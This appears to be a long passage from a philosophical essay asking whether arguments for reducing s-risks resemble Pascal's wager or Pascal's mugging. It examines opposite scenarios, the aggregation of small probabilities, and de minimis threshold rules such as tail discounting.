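For s-risks, take a campaign for laws against software that suffers. In a hopeful scenario, the laws stop an industry that would have caused a million units of suffering. In a perverse one, they give a future dictator the idea of building such software to torment his enemies, which causes a million units that would not otherwise have occurred. If the campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making each of these differences, its expected benefit is:

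0.00001 × 1,000,000 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 0

Now imagine a donor who discovers that laws against cruelty have usually reduced it and have very rarely inspired it. The donor raises the hopeful probability to 3 in 100,000 and lowers the perverse one to 1 in a million:

0.00003 × 1,000,000 − 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 29

The perverse scenario is still possible, but it now takes away only one of the 30 units.

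We can probably always describe an opposite scenario. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, says that people can construct unlimited arguments from mere possibility, because almost any act might lead to a conflict that ends in war. He was writing about nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines and whose enthusiasts hoped to revive frozen corpses.

Hansson accepts some such arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, it is sensible to warn him that it might be loaded, even though nobody has reason to think it is. To separate the good arguments from the bad, Hansson asks whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible, and whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the act.

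The fear that settling other planets will lead to tyranny over several of them passes the second test, because such tyranny is impossible if everyone stays on Earth. The fear that donating to an animal charity will somehow lead to the same tyranny fails it, because keeping the money might do so too. Hilary Greaves defends treating such unpredictable effects as equally likely whichever option we choose in simple cases. Her complex cases are harder, because there are specific reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones.

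One could also dismiss the dictator by saying that serious people do not plan around such stories. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, makes this complaint about philosophers who invent gods with strange motives, and contrasts them with nuclear safety engineers, who consider only realistic possibilities. Defenders of s-risk work should be careful with this reply, because many engineers would also exclude s-risk scenarios such as an interplanetary empire running software that suffers.

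Precedent is a safer answer, but it has to be evidence that the proposed act would work. The fact that factory farming exists does not show that a particular law would reduce suffering. Rendall thinks the case for cutting emissions is strong because scientists understand how greenhouse gases cause warming, whereas for most acts there is no more reason to fear acting than to fear not acting. S-risk work falls between these two cases, and how close it is to either depends on the intervention.

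### When a slight difference is enough

Opposite scenarios are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Rendall borrows an example from Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract aliens who might either save the Earth or destroy it. There is no reason for the two probabilities to be equal. Rendall thinks people should use whatever information they have, even a vague hunch, and does not rule out deciding whether to broadcast *The Simpsons* on that basis.

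How large the difference must be depends on the stakes. Call the probability that an act prevents an s-risk p, the probability that it causes one q, the suffering involved S, and the certain good that the same money could do elsewhere c. The act is the better choice in expectation if:

(p − q) × S > c

If c is one unit and S is a million, p has to exceed q by more than 1 in a million. If S is a trillion, it has to exceed q by only a little more than 1 in a trillion. As the stakes grow, a smaller difference between p and q is enough to decide the matter, and people have less reason to trust their judgement of which is larger. Duncan's doubt about the two gods therefore applies most strongly to defenders who rely on the size of s-risks. It is less of a problem for someone who can show that an act makes a noticeable difference to a fairly likely s-risk.

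### Adding up both sides

Lengthening the list of scenarios makes a difference only if the hopeful ones and their opposites are not equally probable. If 1,000 hopeful scenarios each add 10 units to an act's expected benefit, and 1,000 perverse ones each subtract 10, the sum is zero, as it is for one pair. If the hopeful scenarios each have a probability of 1.01 in 100,000 and the perverse ones 0.99 in 100,000, each pair contributes 0.2 units and 1,000 pairs contribute 200.

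Affecting many scenarios can also make the result more dependable. Imagine that persuading people to care more about suffering would affect 1,000 scenarios, with a 60% chance of preventing one unit of suffering in each and a 40% chance of causing one. The expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per scenario, or 200 in all. If the scenarios are independent, the campaign is almost certain to do more good than harm. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that people who care more about suffering will cause less of it, the expected benefit is still 200 units, but there is a 60% chance of preventing 1,000 units and a 40% chance of causing 1,000.

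Adding up unlikely scenarios requires a complete list of the perverse ones as well as the hopeful ones. Like DiGiovanni, Hansson warns against noticing only the possibilities that support what one already thinks.

Perverse scenarios add to the total probability of an s-risk instead of cancelling their opposites, because they also end in vast suffering. Suppose there are 1,000 independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A law that removes 500 of them but creates 500 new ones that are just as likely leaves the total at about 1%. The aggregation argument could be right about that total without giving anyone a reason to pass the law.

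### Which objections carry over

Applied to s-risks, the rival-gods objection challenges the claim that a given act would reduce their probability, without disputing the probability itself. The objections about mixed strategies, greed and believing without evidence do not apply to s-risks.

Some of Pascal's critics say that people who know nothing about God have no probability to use in the expected value calculation. Critics who decline to assign a probability to s-risks are making the same objection. The objection is weaker for s-risks because there is at least some relevant history.

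Other critics reject the rule that rational people must maximise expected value. Defenders who put the total probability of s-risks at 1% can largely avoid this dispute, since most people already take precautions against risks of that size. But if they put the probability at 1 in a billion and rely on the number of victims to justify prioritising s-risks, they can't avoid the dispute by pointing out that the number of victims is finite.

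## Comparison with Pascal's mugging

Keeping the number of victims finite protects the aggregation argument from the paradoxes of infinity, but not from doubts about acting on very small probabilities. Philosophers often discuss those doubts through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger with an absurd story persuades someone who carefully calculates expected value to hand over his money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, introduced it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). Critics who use the comparison think s-risk researchers are like the mugger because they ask for money now to prevent an enormous but very unlikely harm.

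### A finite offer

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the best-known version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to repay the larger sum.

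The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Only then does the mugger make his final offer, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so his expected gain in days is:

10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99

He hands over the wallet.

Pascal made this easy by settling on a credence before he heard the promise. But the trick also works on someone whose credence keeps falling, provided that the promise grows faster. Suppose Pascal's credence falls tenfold each time the mugger multiplies the promise by a thousand:

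| Happy days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 10 |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1,000 |

To maximise expected value, Pascal should refuse the first two offers and accept either of the other two. If his credence fell a thousandfold from each offer to the next, every offer would have an expected value of 0.001 days, and he would keep his wallet.

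Yudkowsky thought credences might fall too slowly because a gigantic number can have a very short description. Some formal versions of Occam's razor halve the probability of a hypothesis only once for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is already about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with that many threes in it. Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh at the threat, but worried that an AI built to do the calculation would take it seriously.

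The Center for Reducing Suffering retells Pascal's mugging with a stranger who offers "an infinite amount of money" for 100 dollars. This is a mistake, since Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", and an infinite reward would turn the mugging back into Pascal's wager. Because the reward is finite, Pascal cannot use objections that depend on infinity to reject the mugger's offer, and those objections do not show that s-risks differ from the mugging.

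In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to raise the problem he had in mind. He would readily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, so the offer would not tempt him. The problem requires numbers like a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and he thinks it does not arise for stakes that fit inside the visible universe, which has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

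That limit also applies to s-risks, so their stakes can't be raised indefinitely, but it is high. A 1 in 10³⁰ chance of harm to 10³⁵ beings still means 100,000 expected victims, and many people would find acting on that chance as strange as paying the mugger.

### Replies to the mugger

One reply is to make credence in a claim shrink in proportion to the number of people the claimant says they can affect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this. If N people exist and at most ten of them can ever decide everyone's fate, a person picked at random has at most a 10 in N chance of being one of them. If the chance is 1 in N, the expected number of people saved by paying is N × 1/N = 1, whatever number the mugger names.

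Yudkowsky objects that this penalty can make someone impossible to convince. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the victim answers that human senses could never take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The victim later rejects a well-supported theory of physics because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

The victim can partly avoid this by still responding to the evidence. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected number saved rises from one to a billion, and the victim pays despite being almost certain that the mugger is lying. The offer's value then depends on the evidence, not the number promised. Yudkowsky found this reasoning a bit suspicious but had not seen a better alternative.

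Hanson's penalty applies to a person's power over many others, so it lowers the probability that someone can prevent a future with a trillion victims, but not the probability of that future. Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes fit inside the universe. He puts the prior probability that the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived would decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ lives at around 10⁻⁶⁸, but thinks people can overcome it by seeing that they live on Earth.

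Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue to give Pascal a different reply. A stranger asks what would happen if Pascal refused. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he had kept his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger succeeds by drawing attention to the unlikely rewards for paying and away from the equally unlikely rewards for refusing.

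The reasons for refusing the mugger do not let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. A short drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel. The mugger objects that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds, or a quadrillionth of a second later, and so on, with a negligible chance at each moment. The stranger answers that stepping back makes every one of those blows less likely, so Pascal has no reason to ignore them. By the same reasoning, the small probability of each s-risk on a long list is no reason to ignore them if some act makes them less likely.

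Cancelling works only if the possibilities balance almost exactly. If the mugger's promise makes his story even 1% more likely than its opposite, paying gains Pascal:

0.01 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 1 happy day

The expected value of the mugger's offer then equals the value of the wallet, so a larger promise would make handing it over the better choice. A commenter on Sanjay's EA Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* (2022) argues that testimony should count at least slightly in favour of the promised outcome, because people should not be certain that it counts for nothing. Hiller and Hasan reply that this mugger's testimony counts against him, because someone who could provide quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet.

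Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, distinguishes fantastic offers from real long shots. In one case, a shifty man asks for pocket change to cast a spell that he says will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for the same amount and promises that, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek stipulates that both offers have the same expected value, but he would walk away from the man and pay the warlord.

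His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits his view of how the world works, whereas believing in the spell would force him to abandon that view. He proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it happens only in models of the world that they find very unlikely even when combined, but not merely because it is strange. For example, someone equally torn between two theories of physics should not switch on a device that would destroy the world under one of them.

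By this test, most s-risks are more like the snow example than the spell example. Cruel farming on many planets would not break any law of nature. Suffering software is harder to classify, because someone who thinks computers almost certainly can't feel pain may treat it as outlandish. That person could ignore the software scenarios but would still have to consider the ones involving farms and tyrants. Kaczmarek admits that his rule is flawed because it permits people to take outlandish bets as well as ignore them, so someone offered two equally unlikely ones might choose the one with half the reward.

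Another idea is to allow for mistakes in judging tiny probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend warns Pascal that he may misjudge them. Pascal then imagines two equally common kinds of mugger that he cannot tell apart, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so if Pascal judges a mugger to be the kind more likely to be honest, he should halve the value of the offer. He would then refuse an offer that looks worth 1.5 days but still accept one that looks worth 100 days. If he judges a mugger to be the other kind, he should multiply the offer's value by about 5,000. He therefore refuses some honest-looking muggers and pays dishonest-looking ones.

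### Where the tiny probability sits

In a calculation about s-risks, three probabilities may be tiny: the chance that the scenario happens, the chance that the stakes are as large as claimed, and the chance that one act would prevent the harm.

In Bostrom's story, only the scenario is improbable. If the mugger has his powers and keeps his promises, the reward is as large as he says and depends entirely on the wallet. S-risk work can have small probabilities in all three places. Here are some invented figures for a single scenario and for a list of 1,000 independent ones:

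| | One scenario | List of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: at least one happens | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Stakes: the suffering is as great as claimed, if so | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Difference made: one act prevents it, if so | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| All three together | 1 in 100 trillion | about 1 in 100 billion |

The aggregation argument raises the probability in the first row but doesn't change the next two rows. The thousandfold rise in the final figure depends on the table's assumption that the act works equally well against every scenario. An act that works against only one scenario still has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of preventing the claimed harm, however many scenarios are added.

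A longer list may even make the claimed stakes less likely, if its new entries are mostly milder scenarios.

### One in a million

Yudkowsky regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now apply it to any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies to the comparison by arguing that the combined probability of s-risks is too high to neglect.

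Lewis suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging do not apply to a risk if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up gives a probability of at least 1 in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure very rarely causes a fatal crash, but nobody thinks pilots who practise for engine failure are victims of Pascal's mugging. Lewis calls his benchmark very conservative and leaves the exact boundary open, though a chance of 1 in 10 billion does seem Pascalian to him.

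A scenario with a probability of 1 in 100,000 passes the benchmark of 1 in a million on its own. Combining scenarios matters only when each one falls below the benchmark. If 1,000 independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, none passes alone, but their combined probability is about 1 in 100,000, which does. If they all depend on one condition, the combined probability could be as low as 1 in 100 million, which is below the benchmark.

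The critic can accept a total probability of 1% and instead apply the benchmark to the chance that an act makes a difference. If an s-risk has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and an act has a 1 in a million chance of preventing it, the act would make a difference in only 1 in 100 million cases. Lewis's examples suggest the reply that one pilot's briefing or one engineer's inspection also has a minute chance of preventing a disaster, but people judge the whole system of precautions and praise those who do their part carefully.

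*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* puts a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and points out that nobody rejects campaigning simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The essay's guess is that a talented person who spent a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller than the volunteer's.

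An act against an s-risk, like a vote, may slightly change a probability that is not itself tiny. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that making a small difference is always a mugging. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes realistic choices as slight changes of this kind. In the example where the risks total 1%, the act would lower that total to 0.999999%.

An election is certain to happen, the winner's powers are well known, and past results show how close such contests are. But the estimated chance that a lifetime's work would prevent a catastrophe is a guess, and nobody can check a similar guess about s-risks against past cases. To use the comparison with voting, defenders need to explain how the work would lower the risk, as well as show that the combined probability is high.

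### A mugger who cites research

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the mugger's magic powers with published research. A man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and hands over excerpts from real work on humanity's long-term future, suggesting that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years. He then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill.

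Pascal gives the plague a 1 in a billion chance. He also gives a 1 in a million chance to the claim that the pint would make the difference, if the plague is real. Together these come to 1 in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%. The pint is then worth a tenth of a life:

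10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 0.1

That is 2,000 days at the mugger's figure of 20,000 days per life (the dialogue gives 200, which seems to be a slip), and Pascal buys the drink.

The research makes the stakes credible, but it is not evidence for the plague or the brewery's bill. A stranger could play the same trick with s-risks by quoting Baumann on the possible scale of future suffering and then claiming that a pint would prevent it. Even a 10% total probability of s-risks would be no reason to believe his claim about the pint.

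Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that every future choice will be a mugging. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an opposite story, in which the other shop's orange packaging makes a future leader more aggressive. The mugger agrees that both stories are possible but denies that they are equally likely, and even the smallest difference in probability would outweigh the price of the groceries.

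Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works here only if the risks are symmetrical, and they think at least some are. Kaczmarek's rule is less helpful, because colliding with an envoy would not radically change anyone's understanding of the world.

### Lists that anyone can lengthen

Bostrom's mugger makes his offer attractive by increasing the reward, while one of Hiller and Hasan's muggers increases the number of promises. In their version, Pascal first protects himself by lowering his credence roughly as fast as the promised reward grows, so that no single promise is worth his wallet. The mugger then tells him that for every promise of x happy days, 2ˣ silent colleagues are promising the same. If the promise is 100 days, the number of colleagues has 31 digits. Pascal gives the story about the colleagues a chance of only 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but his expected reward is still about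 115,000 happy days.

A list of s-risks could work the same way if its author made up entries at will. Someone could combine 100 kinds of tyrant with 100 kinds of victim on 1,000 planets to get ten million scenarios. A reader who thinks it arrogant to give any of them less than a 1 in a billion chance, and who treats them as independent, would conclude that the chance of at least one happening is about 1%. With five billion entries, that chance would exceed 99%, even though nobody had learned anything about the future.

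It is a mistake to give every new scenario of future suffering the same minimum probability. Yudkowsky rejects a similar demand from his mugger, because a person who gave enough statements a minimum probability would have credences that added up to more than 1. Two billion mutually exclusive scenarios, at 1 in a billion each, would add up to 2. The credences therefore have to shrink as the list grows. If the first scenario has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the total is never more than 1 in 50,000, however long the list.

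Padding a list of risks has a more limited effect than the mugger's trick, because the total probability cannot exceed 100%, while the mugger can always claim higher stakes. But padding that raises the total from 1 in a million to 1% would be enough to mislead a donor.

Sanjay's post includes a joke s-risk in which goblins will appear at the winter solstice of 2027 and make everyone endure unbearable smells for a googolplex years, unless people give 90% of their income to Sanjay. He asks whether there is any reason to think that the donations would make the goblins less likely to appear rather than more. There is no such reason, and adding a thousand similar risks would not create one.

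*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sets a stricter test for claims about enormous stakes. Before being swayed by such a claim, people should be confident of a lower bound on its probability and an upper bound on its impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as large. Defenders of s-risk work would find the lower bound hardest to supply. But Baumann's main examples, unlike the goblins, have historical precedents. His category of unforeseen s-risks is easier to abuse, because nobody can check how many scenarios it contains. It should appear on the list once, with a single probability for everything in it.

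## Rules for ignoring small risks, and what a list does to them

Many people would refuse the mugger without calculating anything, because his story is too unlikely. A threshold rule generalises this response by letting a decision-maker ignore any risk below a set probability. Risk managers call it a de minimis rule, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A critic who accepts such a rule could set aside each s-risk scenario in turn while admitting that all of them are possible.

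### Why people set thresholds

People often ignore small risks in daily life. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) imagines that he is cooking and finds he is missing an ingredient. He would consider how long a trip to the shop would take and whether the shop is open, but probably not whether he might kill someone on the drive, though he knows he could.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero. Others have since proposed exact thresholds, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects:

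| Who proposed it | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a man's chance of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance that a fair coin lands tails at least 50 times in a row |

A probability of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold, just above Condorcet's and about 20 billion times Monton's. Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019 as a way to resist Pascal's mugger, thinks people may choose their own thresholds within reason. Kosonen finds this more acceptable for private choices than for ethics, where the question is which option is better rather than which one someone prefers.

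Regulators have more practical reasons for ignoring small risks. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government, agencies lack the resources to deal with every low-risk substance, and a threshold spares them from scientific judgements based on little evidence. Industry likes thresholds because they make regulation more predictable. The US Food and Drug Administration once used the term "de minimis" for a dye with an estimated cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

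The philosopher Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not a slightly larger one. His answer, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, is that the threshold is vague. People can disagree about whether a risk of 1 in a million is negligible and still agree that 1 in a trillion is, just as they can disagree about who is tall and still agree that basketball players are.

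Peterson rejects two rules for ignoring small risks without setting a numerical threshold. The first ignores a man-made risk if it is no more probable than the same kind of risk in nature. But some natural risks, such as the radioactive gas radon, are worth worrying about. The second ignores a risk if nobody could later establish whether the harm had happened. Against this he uses Hansson's example of three substances that each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point. If the chance was almost zero before, doctors can identify the victims. If it was 1%, they can only tell from statistics that there were some. If it was 10%, the extra deaths disappear among random variations, so the rule would ignore the third substance even though it adds as much risk as the other two.

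Neither of these rules would help a critic of s-risks much. Nobody has observed a natural s-risk to compare with the man-made ones, and suffering on such a scale would be hard to miss. A critic who wants to ignore s-risks because they are improbable therefore needs a probability threshold, even a vague one.

The cutoff could also apply to expected harm instead of probability, as the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel proposed. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a million units of suffering is 10 units in expectation, which might be too much to ignore. But this version has a similar weakness, because anyone can divide a risk of 10 units into a hundred risks of 0.1 units each.

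### Hundreds of chemicals in the water

Regulators faced this problem long before anyone wrote about s-risks. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* notes that it would hardly be comforting to learn that no chemical in drinking water carries a yearly cancer risk above 1 in 10 million if there were hundreds of such chemicals.

An agency that checked chemicals one by one would approve 500 of them if each were exactly at that limit. Their combined risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 1 in 290 over a 70-year life. In a country of 300 million people, one such chemical would cause about 30 cancers a year, and all 500 would cause about 15,000.

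The National Academies worry less about a single substance that reaches people through water, air and food. One or two of these routes usually account for most of the exposure, so the total is unlikely to be more than a few times the exposure from the largest route. The same would be true of a list of s-risks dominated by one or two scenarios. Applying a threshold to each entry causes the largest error when a list has many entries of similar size.

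One remedy is to make the limit for each substance stricter when there are more substances. The Food and Drug Administration does this to allow for accumulation. Proposed thresholds for radiation are typically higher than the agency's levels for food additives, because there are far fewer sources of radiation than there are additives.

For a list of s-risks, one could set an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 and divide it by the number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, the rule would ignore only those with a probability of 1 in 10 million or less, so scenarios at 1 in 100,000 would all count. The ignored scenarios could never add up to more than 1 in 10,000. This is a reasonable rule, but it requires a count of the scenarios, including the ones nobody has thought of, and they are harder to count than chemicals, which come in separate kinds.

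### Dividing a risk until it disappears

A threshold for ignoring small risks can give different answers depending on how a risk is divided. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of it happening in any particular minute is about 1 in 5 billion. The same problem arises even with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, because the risk in each slice falls below it if the century is divided into slices of about a seventh of a millisecond.

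Kosonen gives a similar example in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. An engineered pandemic might be fairly likely this century but very unlikely to destroy humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. She says it would be "mad" to ignore pandemics for that reason, but it is hard to explain why under the simplest threshold rules.

In a more ordinary case described by Smith, a man wants to drill into his wall to hang a painting, and 1 in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally dangerous. If he ignores risks below 1 in 15,000, he has to take asbestos seriously. But if he considers the two colours separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he can ignore both and drill.

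One could try to prevent this by treating equally good or bad outcomes as the same outcome. Blue and brown asbestos would then count as one outcome, and so would 1,000 s-risk scenarios that each caused exactly a million units of suffering. But real scenarios would differ at least slightly in how bad they were.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that a rule for ignoring small probabilities can treat two nearly identical risks differently. Boris and Doris are military commanders with identical new missiles to test, and each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and hitting civilians. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would be equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101, so it would also kill 100 people on average if it went astray. If both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3%, Boris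 must consider the deaths, but Doris may ignore both of her 0.2% risks and fire.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes another remedy, which is to group neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to pass the threshold. That would stop Doris, because 99 deaths and 101 deaths are close neighbours. But if groups can grow until they pass, almost nothing is ignored. On a list of scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each, any ten neighbours together reach 1 in 10,000. If the groups have a maximum size, someone has to choose it, and a different choice can change the decision.

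A rule could instead limit the total probability that a person may ignore. Pruss (2022) argues that such a rule doesn't settle which improbable results to ignore. He describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is a million dollars, the game is worth about half a million on average, but each result has a probability of only about 1 in a million. Ignoring every improbable result would leave the player with nothing to consider. Under a limit on the total, the player would still have to decide whether to ignore the small prizes or the large ones first.

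### One risk at a time, or all of them together

Lundgren and Stefánsson think these difficulties can't be fixed. They first argue that no threshold suits every situation. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death might seem negligible to a community of 100 people, but the same risk to each of eight billion people would mean about 800,000 deaths. Even Peterson's threshold of 1 in a trillion would allow 100 million deaths in a population of 10²⁰. The threshold therefore has to depend on the context, and someone has to decide how broadly to define that context.

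If a new chemical gives each of ten million people a 1 in a million chance of dying, and they live in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people, the chance of a death in any one town is about 1 in 1,000. Each town council might reasonably call that negligible and approve the chemical, but the country should expect about ten deaths and is almost certain to have at least one. Lundgren and Stefánsson take it as obvious that a death is not negligible if it is certain to happen. So when each town applies the rule for ignoring small risks separately, the rule allows a harm it was not meant to allow.

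In Kosonen's example, someone at a party fires a gun into the air. The guests enjoy a few seconds of excitement, and each has a negligible chance of being hit by the falling bullet, but the bullet has a high chance of hitting somebody. If every guest ignores their own risk, the shot looks better for each of them even though it is worse for the group.

The alternative is to apply the rule to the whole population and all its risks at once. A regulator would then have to consider the chemical's effects on future people and other chemicals that companies might introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody with ordinary knowledge and abilities can do this, so a properly applied threshold doesn't make decisions easier. If people may choose between the local and the global method, they can get whichever answer they like.

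Critics who use a probability threshold to dismiss s-risks must choose whether to apply it to each scenario or to all of them together. If they apply it to each scenario, they can dismiss the whole list, but they could also dismiss pandemics or car accidents by splitting them into unlikely scenarios. If they apply it to the whole list, they need to estimate the total probability, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. They also have no obvious reason to group only s-risks together. The combined probability of s-risks, nuclear war, pandemics and every other disaster would exceed any sensible threshold.

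Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the rule for practical risk analysis. They point out that the debate has mostly treated risk in terms of probability, and also consider approaches that give more weight to uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in their rejoinder *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, quote Aven and Seif's description of the rule as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They grant that parts of the original argument needed clarifying, but, as their title indicates, the disagreement is now over whether a knowledge threshold can save the rule.

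A knowledge threshold would depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrated the difference in 2020 with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The chance of heads is 50% for both, but people can be much more confident of that figure for the fair coin. Lundgren and Stefánsson thought that taking the evidence into account would not fix the threshold rule, because anyone who sets a threshold for any level of confidence must still choose whether to apply it locally or globally.

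They seem to be right, since perfect evidence about each of the ten million people would not make the ten deaths negligible. But a knowledge threshold would still make s-risks harder to ignore. If people may dismiss a risk only when they have good evidence that it is small, a critic who says that nobody can estimate the probability of s-risks cannot dismiss them.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that ignore small risks completely. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the rule ranks the paints as equally good, although one is plainly better. The rule would likewise give nobody a reason to prefer a law with no chance of leading to an s-risk over an otherwise identical law with a 1 in 20,000 chance.

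The obvious repair is to use small risks to break ties, which settles the choice of paint. Kosonen shows that it does not always work. In her example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and two gambles pay as follows:

| Number drawn | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | Nothing | Nothing |

B is never worse than A, and it is better if the number is 50. But someone who ignores any outcome with a probability below 3% will ignore the $100 prize in both gambles. That leaves A with 50 chances in 99 of winning $10, worth about $5.05, and B with 49 chances in 98, worth $5. The person therefore chooses A, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because there is no tie.

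### Cutting off only the worst outcomes

Kosonen considers a rule, tail discounting, that avoids both this mistake and the problem of partitions. It orders all the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores only the two ends. At the bad end, a person ignores the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on, for as long as their combined probability stays below the threshold. This also answers Pruss's question about which outcomes to ignore first.

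Take the list of 1,000 scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each, and assume this time that no two can happen together, so that their total is exactly 1%. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the three ways of applying the rule give very different results:

| The threshold applies to | Scenarios ignored | Probability that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each scenario separately | All 1,000 | None |
| The list as a whole | None | 1% |
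| The worst tail | About 10 | About 0.99% |

Dividing the scenarios more finely makes no real difference to the tail. If someone splits each scenario into ten, about 100 of the new ones fall below the cutoff, but they have the same combined probability as the original ten.

This version of the threshold rule suits the aggregation argument best because it makes the total probability decisive. If each scenario instead had a probability of 1 in 100 million, the total would be 1 in 100,000 and the whole list would fall within the tail. A defender of the argument who can show that the total is well above the threshold has a good reply to anyone who follows the rule.

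This reply has a drawback, though, because cutting off the tail removes the worst scenarios. In the earlier lopsided example, where one scenario out of 1,000 accounts for nearly all the expected harm, it removes only about 1% of the probability of an s-risk but reduces the expected harm from about 10,010 units to about 10. Kosonen also describes a milder version, which treats the outcomes in the tail as no worse than the first outcome outside it, but it gives almost the same result here. So the rule would still give s-risks some weight, but might give them far less priority than expected value does.

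The rule favours work on extinction more. Kosonen explains in the interview that extinction is probably not at either end of the range, since some futures are better and some are worse. A person following the rule would therefore have to consider extinction even if it were very unlikely. Futures worse than extinction are at the bottom by definition. Futures that mix happiness and suffering could be anywhere in the range, depending on how much their happiness counts. Someone who thinks that ten billion happy beings outweigh one unhappy one might put Althaus and Gloor's example near the top.

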